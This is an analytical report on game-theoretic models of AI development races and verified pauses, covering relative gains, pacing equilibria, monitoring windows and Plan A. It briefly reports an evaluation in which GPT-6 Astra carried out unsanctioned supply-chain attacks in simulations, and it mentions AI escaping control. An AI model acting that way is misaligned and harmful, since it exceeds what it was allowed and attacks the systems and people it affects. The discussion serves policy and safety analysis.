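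*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much higher success rate than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% on hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Capability is also growing faster than the institute had estimated. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These figures show that AI is becoming more useful for attack, but they do not measure g. Breaking into an undefended test network falls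 far short of forcing a government to make concessions, and better AI also helps defenders find weaknesses.

Codebreaking has drawn a more direct response from the US government. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that the administration asked them to pause this work, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it.

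The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). As of 4 December, neither the agency nor either company had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

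In this case, concern about a rival's gains led a government to seek restraint. A discovery worth 1 to the United States is worth only 1 − k if China steals all of it, and even less if it exposes American systems. But the request was unilateral. It protects a lead and gives China no reason to slow down in return.

### What governments say about falling behind

Official language in both the United States and China treats AI as a contest. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. China's State Council, in its 2017 plan for AI development, described AI as a new focus of international competition and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. Chinese officials also worry about being excluded. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Premier Li Qiang had warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few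 countries and companies.

Analysts have made similar claims. Aschenbrenner, for example, warns that a lag of months could become permanent. His warning concerns g as much as the size of the prize, since a permanent lag matters most if the leader can exploit it.

None of these statements shows how much weight a government puts on its rival's payoff. Even a government with k = 0 would want to win if the prize were large enough, as in the prisoner's dilemma at Z = 8. Leaders may also talk about a race to win support for spending or resist regulation.

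The losses governments accept to hold a rival back are better evidence. If a state accepts a loss of 1 to deny its rival a gain of 4, its k is at least 0.25, provided it has no other reason to act. American export controls on advanced chips involve this kind of tradeoff, because they sacrifice American companies' sales to limit China's computing power. Estimating k from them would require knowing what officials expected each side to lose. The estimate would also not show whether the concern came from a fixed preference or from a fear of coercion that would fade if the danger did.

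### Danger, diffusion and shared income

A catastrophe that would ruin both states gives them a common interest in avoiding it, but concern for relative gains weakens the effect of that interest. At Z = 4 and k = 0, mutual restraint is better than breakout if the risk of catastrophe from racing exceeds 34%. This threshold rises to 47% at k = 0.3, 57% at k = 0.5 and 73% at k = 0.8. Read literally, the formula implies that a state takes some comfort from its rival's ruin, an odd assumption about a government that fears its rival because it wants to survive. The coercion version avoids this problem and gives the same thresholds. In that version, the state values its own survival in full, but a lead is worth more to it if it survives.

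Lieshout argues, more hopefully, that a state will accept an alliance that benefits its partner more if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. An AI that escapes control could be that enemy if both governments took the danger seriously. The capabilities that give AI strategic value also provide some evidence of this danger. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

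A lead also matters less if the rival can copy it before the leader can use it. If the rival recovers half of every lead by then, g falls by half. When g starts at 1, halving it would lower k from 0.5 to about 0.33 and the discount factor that restraint requires from 0.5 to about 0.29. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how fast capabilities spread. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on its cyber tests, and later found a narrower gap. It cautioned that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

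A short lag can still be a large lead when capability grows quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, a leader 6 months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, or about 2.4 times as long if the doubling time is 4.7 months. Diffusion therefore reduces concern for relative gains only if the lag shrinks as growth speeds up, or if the leader needs longer than the lag to turn its lead into coercion.

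Finally, much of what AI produces, such as medical advances and higher productivity, can make both countries better off, but one side can gain strategic control only if the other loses it. An agreement can therefore provide shared benefits and still leave a dispute over control. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed. India had accepted less territory than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed.

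Shared income can still outweigh concern for relative gains if it depends on restraint and is large enough. For mutual restraint to be worth as much as breakout at Z = 4, each state would need an extra 0.47 per round at k = 0.3. The amount rises to 1.5 at k = 0.5 and 6.9 at k = 0.8, which is almost three times the original payoff from mutual restraint. A state would need more if its rival received the larger share.

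## Pacing development under a shared risk of disaster

In the examples so far, a race carried the same risk of catastrophe however far it went. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets the risk depend on how far AI capability has outrun safety. In their model, two profit-maximising AI firms choose how fast to develop AI, without government restraint. Profits grow as AI improves, so the model shows how rising stakes affect restraint when both sides share the danger. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

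### How the model works

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. (The letter g had a different meaning in the previous section.) Pacing means developing at speed g, so that capability grows at the same rate as the threshold.

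There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, or rate of disaster per unit of time, which may rise with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold remain risky until safety catches up.

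Before any disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Here α is the return to a firm's own capability, and β, which is smaller, is the harm from its rival's capability. Profits grow at rate α − β, which is below the discount rate r, if both firms race side by side, and at rate g(α − β) if both pace.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and the hazard is 0.9 above the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, a racing firm's own development raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10% a year, the discount rate is 30% a year and the hazard is 9% a year.

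### Three regions

Let C be the value of joint pacing and R the value of joint racing, each divided by a firm's current profits. Here they cover the whole future instead of a single round. If the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, a constant hazard λ gives

C = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Growth in profits works like a lower discount rate, and the hazard works like a higher one. In the example, C is 0.400 and R is 0.345.

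When the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard:

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

It is also an average of the hazards the firms would face during the race, with more weight on dates that contribute more to the value of racing.

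Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow down. Below this cutoff, joint pacing cannot last, because a firm that races always gets at least R, the value of joint racing. Its rival can at most race too, so the firm's profits are no lower and its risk no higher than if both raced.

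A second cutoff determines whether racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. A firm that is slightly ahead and level with the threshold gets a payoff of R if it races. If it paces, it is safe for as long as its lead lasts, but its profits grow only at gα − β, so pacing is worth 1 / (r + β − gα). Racing is at least as good if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α. This cutoff is higher than the first because a firm that slows down alone gives up the same growth from its own development, but its rival does not slow down in return.

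| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and safety threshold, not on how the firms reached them. The example is in the middle region, at 0.9. Both firms prefer joint pacing, but each would race if it expected its rival to race regardless, as in a stag hunt.

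Two AI executives have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier modeling paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

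Pacing in the middle region also depends on where the firms start. If one is ahead, the pacing equilibrium requires the leader to stay at the threshold while its rival races to catch up. With a lead of 0.1, or one year of racing, the wait lasts two years. Waiting is worth 0.370 to the leader if both firms pace afterwards, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after it catches up. Racing immediately is worth 0.345. With a lead of more than about 0.29, or roughly three years of racing, the leader prefers to race even against a rival that would pace.

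Restraint can also come too late. If both firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the risk continues during the pause. In the example, pausing is worthwhile only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold, and firms further above it keep racing. The longest pause they would accept is about 15 months.

### A steeper return to capability

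Suppose α rises from 2 to 3, so that a firm's own racing raises its profits by 30% a year instead of 20%.

| | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Upper cutoff | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Value of joint pacing (C) | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Value of joint racing (R) | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Equilibria at a hazard of 0.9 | Racing and pacing | Only racing |

The same hazard is now below the lower cutoff. Pacing is possible only if α is at most 2.8. At α = 3, both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The race leads to disaster after about 11 years on average, but they value the faster growth until then more than slower growth that could last forever.

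In the growth condition, stakes that rose in proportion made restraint easier because breaking out forfeited a growing benefit. Here the race produces growth. A higher α adds twice as much to the growth rate of two racing firms as to that of two pacing firms, so it raises R faster than C. The level of profits does not affect C or R, because both are measured relative to current profits. If AI became ten times as profitable at every level of capability, pacing and racing would both be worth ten times as much, and the regions would stay the same.

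A higher β makes pacing easier. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 while α stays at 2, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each firm loses more from its rival's progress in a joint race. The upper cutoff does not change, so racing also remains an equilibrium.

A steeper return to capability, meaning a higher α, can end restraint, but less easily if danger builds up as the race goes on. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit above the threshold, which also gives an effective hazard of 0.9 when α is 2. Raising α to 3 increases the effective hazard to 1.12, because faster profit growth gives more weight to the later and more dangerous part of the race. Pacing therefore remains possible at that value and ends only when α exceeds about 3.6.

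Below the lower cutoff, "only racing" means that no subgame-perfect equilibrium contains permanent joint pacing from the threshold, whatever threats the firms make. Other patterns, such as the firms taking turns slowing down, are harder to exclude. Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual joint racing is the only outcome if the firms also discount the future heavily enough. At α = 3 and a hazard of 0.9, their result requires a discount rate above 4.1, but the example uses 3.

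### The same test at every level

Fudenberg and Koh also consider profits that do not grow exponentially. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional return to a firm's own development, permanent joint pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the firms will pass through. When pacing meets this condition, the grim trigger sustains it.

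Temptation does not appear in this test because each firm sees the other's capability at once and can respond immediately, so a firm that breaks out gains nothing extra before the race begins. Restraint then requires only that the value of cooperation, C minus R, is not negative.

When profits are exponential in capability, two firms tied at capability x earn e^((α−β)x) times what they would earn if tied at capability 0. This factor multiplies the value of pacing and the value of racing equally, so if pacing is better at one capability level, it is better at all of them.

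With other profit paths, firms can pass the test today and fail it later. Suppose that α is 2 up to some capability level and 3 beyond it, perhaps because AI can then automate research. With a hazard of 0.9, the firms would race once they reached that level, so permanent pacing is impossible even if they are still far below it. When a breakout earned a full round of temptation, the expected breakdown undid restraint immediately. Here, the firms can still pace until they are about 0.11 units below that level, and then race.

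### Patience and safety progress

With constant stakes, patience helped because a state had to weigh an immediate gain against later losses. Here patience matters through its influence on the effective hazard. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate. If it rises during the race, more patient firms give more weight to the most dangerous years. With the rising hazard described above and α = 2, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, and only pacing remains. Raising the discount rate to 7 lowers the effective hazard to 0.47, and only racing remains.

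Faster safety progress helps more directly, because firms that pace can then grow faster without risk. With α = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing becomes possible again if g rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and it is the only equilibrium if g exceeds 0.7. If the hazard rises with distance, faster safety progress also makes the race less dangerous, which works against restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that the benefit to firms that pace is at least as large as this opposing effect. But safety progress cannot always remove the racing equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a hazard that rises by less than 4 per unit, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

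### When internal models stay hidden

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. In another version of the model, a new capability stays hidden for a lag L and starts to affect profits and risk only when the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks out can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival then races too, the lead never closes. With a constant hazard, the value of this breakout is

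(1 − e^(−mL)) / m + e^(−mL)R, where m = r − α + βg + λ

With the original numbers, m is 2.4. The value starts at 0.345 with no lag and rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows. It passes 0.400, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.61, or six years if one unit is ten years. For other hazards, the table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last.

| Hazard | Longest lag | In years |
|---|---|---|
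| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any |

The figures in years depend on the length of a time unit. If one unit were two years, the limit at a hazard of 0.9 would be about 15 months, but the same parameters would then give an implausible discount rate of 150% a year.

Rising returns shorten the acceptable lag well before they make pacing impossible. At a hazard of 0.9, raising α from 2 to 2.5 cuts the acceptable lag from 0.61 to 0.15. Two firms that were pacing successfully might need much better information about each other as AI became more valuable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could reveal internal progress through an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that assesses AI systems. But the calculation assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its release. If the model could escape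 or cause harm inside the company, a secret breakout would be riskier and so less attractive.

*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason why faster detection might not always help. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never resume, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. Immediate stopping is then no longer an equilibrium, and becomes one again only when detection is even faster.

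### Earlier models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses once how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the highest remaining score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1 and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams know both capabilities, the chance is 67%, because the leader cuts safety when the other team is close behind.

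*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state with the higher score usually, but not always, wins. Making capabilities public can then reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. But if a small lead almost decides the race, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each state know only its own. In both models, the players choose their safety level once, so no one can reward a rival's caution or punish a breach.

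*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a contest over time in which two states gain knowledge at random intervals and decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The game ends when one of them wins or causes a disaster. The paper considers only strategies that depend on the states' current knowledge, which excludes agreements that states enforce by responding to each other's past conduct.

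They found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if better engineering cut the hazard above the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4, pacing would become impossible, and the firms would move from a path with no risk to a race with some risk. Safety work supports pacing if it raises the capability that firms can reach safely, but it may undermine pacing if it only makes reckless development less dangerous.

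Unlike the three earlier models, Fudenberg and Koh's model has no winner. A lead brings higher profits, but it never ends the contest or lets one side dictate to the other. The model therefore suits a long commercial rivalry better than a race in which the first state to reach AGI might gain lasting control.

### Changing the assumptions

The assumption that safety progresses at a fixed speed is a strong one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models safety knowledge as depending on how much computing power AI companies devote to safety research, which stronger models may make more productive. In one scenario, whose figures are illustrative and not estimates, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing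 power goes to capability research would stretch this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Raising the share of computing power for safety research from 5% to 25% at every company, without a rule on speed, would reduce the chance from 75% only to 53.6%.

Extra safety effort therefore helps in this scenario, but much less than slowing down. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so it leaves each company's gain from racing intact. However, each company in Gan's model chooses one constant research share and cannot respond to the others, so the figures show how much the companies could gain by pacing together but not whether they would keep to a shared pace.

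If stronger models speed up safety research, a pause also slows the research meant to make resuming safe. Racing would then look less dangerous than with a fixed g, and the safe speed would depend on how capable the firms already were.

Considering only two players probably makes restraint look easier than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most capable system, so a third company that raced ahead would expose two pacing companies to the same danger as if they had raced too. Gan found that adding companies makes each one race harder, since each bears a smaller share of the harm it may cause. He also found that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

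Coordination can be possible even with more than two players. *Racing to Ruin* shows that two firms that observe each other perfectly never develop beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain from being further ahead of a rival that has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops at that point knows that the others will see it and stop too, until the last one has no reason to continue alone. This requires every firm to be rational and visible to the others.

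The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society. A small additional loss can be enough. At α = 3 and a hazard of 0.9, where only racing was possible, joint pacing becomes as valuable as joint racing if a disaster also costs each firm about seven months of profits at the rate it is then earning. A government that fears for its population would lose far more. Other costs of a race, such as military spending or a higher risk of war, would also favour pacing, but the model includes no direct cost of development.

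## The shrinking time to answer a secret breakout

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can hide a breakout for a fixed length of time. But a rival also needs enough time to act after discovering the breakout. The response window is the time a state has to answer a secret breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which this window shrinks even though both states comply.

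### The agreement under test

Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

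In the scenario, the governments reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. They jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI companies in the scenario also publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, discussed it in 80,000 Hours' podcast *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to the podcast's summary, verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and the plan's authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

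Under Plan A, the world's stock of computing power keeps growing throughout. Gan asks whether a pause can survive that growth.

### Why a fixed lead buys less time

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap closes, and the follower has to rely more on its own, much slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag.

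If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. A ratio of about 3.9 makes the catch-up take twice as long as the original lag.

During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that breaks out two years into the pause starts from the same capability as it had at the beginning, but does research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. It does not fall to a quarter because extra compute does not speed up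 diffusion.

A fixed time limit for detecting violations therefore becomes too long. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout would catch it in time at the start of the pause, but too late a year into it.

The leader could also pause alone, but not for long. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause lowers the risk to 29% if the leader pauses alone and keeps working on safety, and to 27% if both countries pause. After 12 months, the follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone, but a mutual pause can continue, lowering the risk to 7% at 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than any human scientist ends the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

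### The two limits on monitoring

Gan's payoffs are C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for both countries. They come from the earlier formulas for survival and control with Z = 4, except that the risk when only one country races is 20% instead of 40%. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation of 0.7 and a value of cooperation of 1.5.

At each review date, the two states agree on a level of monitoring, pay for it and then privately choose between restraint and breakout. If one breaks out, monitoring detects it at an average rate of f times per month. If the breakout is detected within the response window of w months, the other state can resume racing, and both then receive R. Otherwise, the state that broke out receives T and its rival receives S.

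The chance that a breakout goes undiscovered for the whole window is e^(−fw). A state that breaks out therefore expects

e^(−fw) × T + (1 − e^(−fw)) × R

Restraint gives it C. Subtracting R from both and rearranging shows that restraint is at least as good when

fw ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R))

With Gan's payoffs, the right side is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. At the start, when the window is 12 months, f must be at least 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of catching a breakout in time is only 32%, but this is enough to deter it because being caught cuts a state's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

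Monitoring sets the other limit because it lowers each state's payoff by 27f. A state will refuse the agreement and race instead if that loss exceeds the value of cooperation. If the value of cooperation is 1.5, f can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Cost to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
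| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

The limits meet when the window is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than cooperation is worth.

Here temptation and the value of cooperation stay constant while compute grows. More compute shortens the time in which a response can still work, which makes deterrence harder. In the growth condition, by contrast, restraint failed when temptation outgrew the value of cooperation, and the rival could always respond one round later.

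Deterring a breakout is also a weaker goal than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times the value of cooperation. An agreement that deters a government with these payoffs would give little protection against one that had misjudged its chances or wanted control more than its rival believed.

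### How the closing date moves

The table shows how long the states can sustain restraint when Gan changes one assumption at a time. The planned pause lasts 36 months.

| Change to the main example | Last month at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
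| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the window the states need to 3.45 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed, so restraint holds at every date when one could. Doubling the cost raises the required window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available at the start.

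Unequal shares of control matter because each state has to find restraint worthwhile. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race, it has the same share under mutual restraint, and the follower has 45%. Cooperation is then worth slightly less to the follower (1.44 instead of 1.5), but its temptation to break out rises from 0.7 to 0.88, since a successful breakout would still win everything. A larger share for the follower has the opposite effect and extends the agreement.

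Gan derives the follower's window but sets the leader's at 12 months. If the leader's window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months' worth of full-speed progress would make the leader's breakout decisive, restraint ends at month 12.4.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example has little computing power, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the states would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

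If the countries are also equal in capability, a breakout puts one of them ahead immediately, so the window has to measure something else. Gan supposes that a breakout becomes decisive once it covers as much ground as L months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. After t months of pause, the window is

12 × log₂(1 + (2^(L/12) − 1) / 2^(t/12))

If L is 12, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. Restraint lasts until month 5.7 if L is 9, month 12.4 if L is 12 and month 22.8 if L is 18. An L of 6 rules out restraint from the start.

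A leader can lengthen the window by protecting its lead. In the main example, halving diffusion, perhaps through better security for algorithms, adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, perhaps through chip controls, adds 1.3 months. In Plan A, by contrast, Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models, partly so that other companies and countries can catch up. Publication may make the agreement more attractive to China and would make some violations easier to spot, but it would also remove the lead that gives the United States time to respond.

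### A threat worth carrying out

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the state that discovers it would resume racing. With Gan's payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. Resuming recovers half of the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but it adds 0.6 in costs and loses 0.2 through the added risk to the state's survival.

The leader's threat to race can lose its credibility when racing is very dangerous. At an 80% risk of catastrophe, half of the control is worth only 0.4, less than the extra cost of racing, so a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting. If the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it from breaking out.

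Gan reaches this result by replacing the main example's risks with the scenario's own, which are 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause and 80% for a race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Restraint is then sustainable until month 10.4. But the research that makes the threat credible depends on the pause lasting through the first six months, when nothing would deter a breakout.

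If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to answer a breakout would be credible from the start, but avoiding a race would be worth less. The states would stop paying for monitoring at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. This kind of agreement can therefore last only if the states fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that neither would answer a breakout.

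### What the dates depend on

Gan's payoffs and dates are illustrative. He notes that there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. Other inputs, including a full-speed path of 18 months with a 75% risk, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents them as examples.

The dates also depend on what makes a breakout decisive. In the main example, the follower wins by passing the leader's frozen position. But if the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to reach AI better than any human scientist, at month 39.6. Passing the leader is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation. The AI Futures Project uses a more distant threshold, an intelligence explosion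 in which AI rapidly improves itself, and estimates that a project on hidden chips would need more than a decade to set one off.

Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A's five-year pause begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts, where Gan's model ends, so the 18.9-month figure is also not an estimate of how long Plan A's pause would last.

An expected breakdown could also bring the closing date forward. Gan examines each review date separately and keeps C at 2.5, as if a compliant pause would run to its end. If the prospect of an early collapse lowered C to 2.2, the states would need a window of 13.6 months. That is longer than the window they have at the start, so the agreement could never begin. But Gan also notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier.

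Other conclusions do not depend on the numbers. If research capacity keeps growing while capability stays frozen, the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to this time, so it rises without limit. With constant payoffs and monitoring costs, a long enough pause therefore becomes unsustainable well before its planned end. A government also cannot judge how much time it has from its visible lead, because the lead stays the same while the time shrinks.

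### The defector's head start

In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a technology that could verify such an agreement. Each AI chip would carry a security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had computed, or stop it from running computations that broke agreed rules.

Their model gives mutual restraint a value of 1 and winning a race a value of U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first state to break out would otherwise win with probability h, restraint is stable when

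U × (1 − p) × h < 1

With U = 1.5 and p = 10%, h must be below 74%. With U = 2, it must be below 56%, or below 75% if p is one third. Fast detection keeps h close to 50%, since the rival can join the race before the first state builds much of a lead. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, which makes breakout somewhat more tempting than the model implies.

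Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two types of agreement. In one, chips only report what they compute, and states punish violations by other means. In the other, chips enforce the rules themselves. They expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases, because a state that discovers a breakout can respond at once. Enforcement by chips prevents states from simply walking away, but if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the rival would need time to free them. That time could matter, because in Gan's results a two-month delay in resuming development brings the closing date forward by eight months.

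If breaking the rules for a few hours could win the contest, no response would be fast enough, and only chips that enforce the rules could prevent the breakout. Aarne and Petrie did not consider such a quick win particularly plausible in 2025.

### Destroying the extra compute

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A itself could bring contests close to that speed. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

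Plan A's proposed solution is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side could also hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Kokotajlo wants any new race to start with roughly the compute that existed before the deal. Gan's model does not include this response. If the destruction were quick and certain, a late breakout would gain little from the accumulated compute, and the time to respond would stop shrinking.

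Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke out, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would be left with the chips they had stored before the deal. China would have far fewer of these, so its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. Beijing might prefer to join the race. An empty threat to resume racing creates the same problem in Gan's model.

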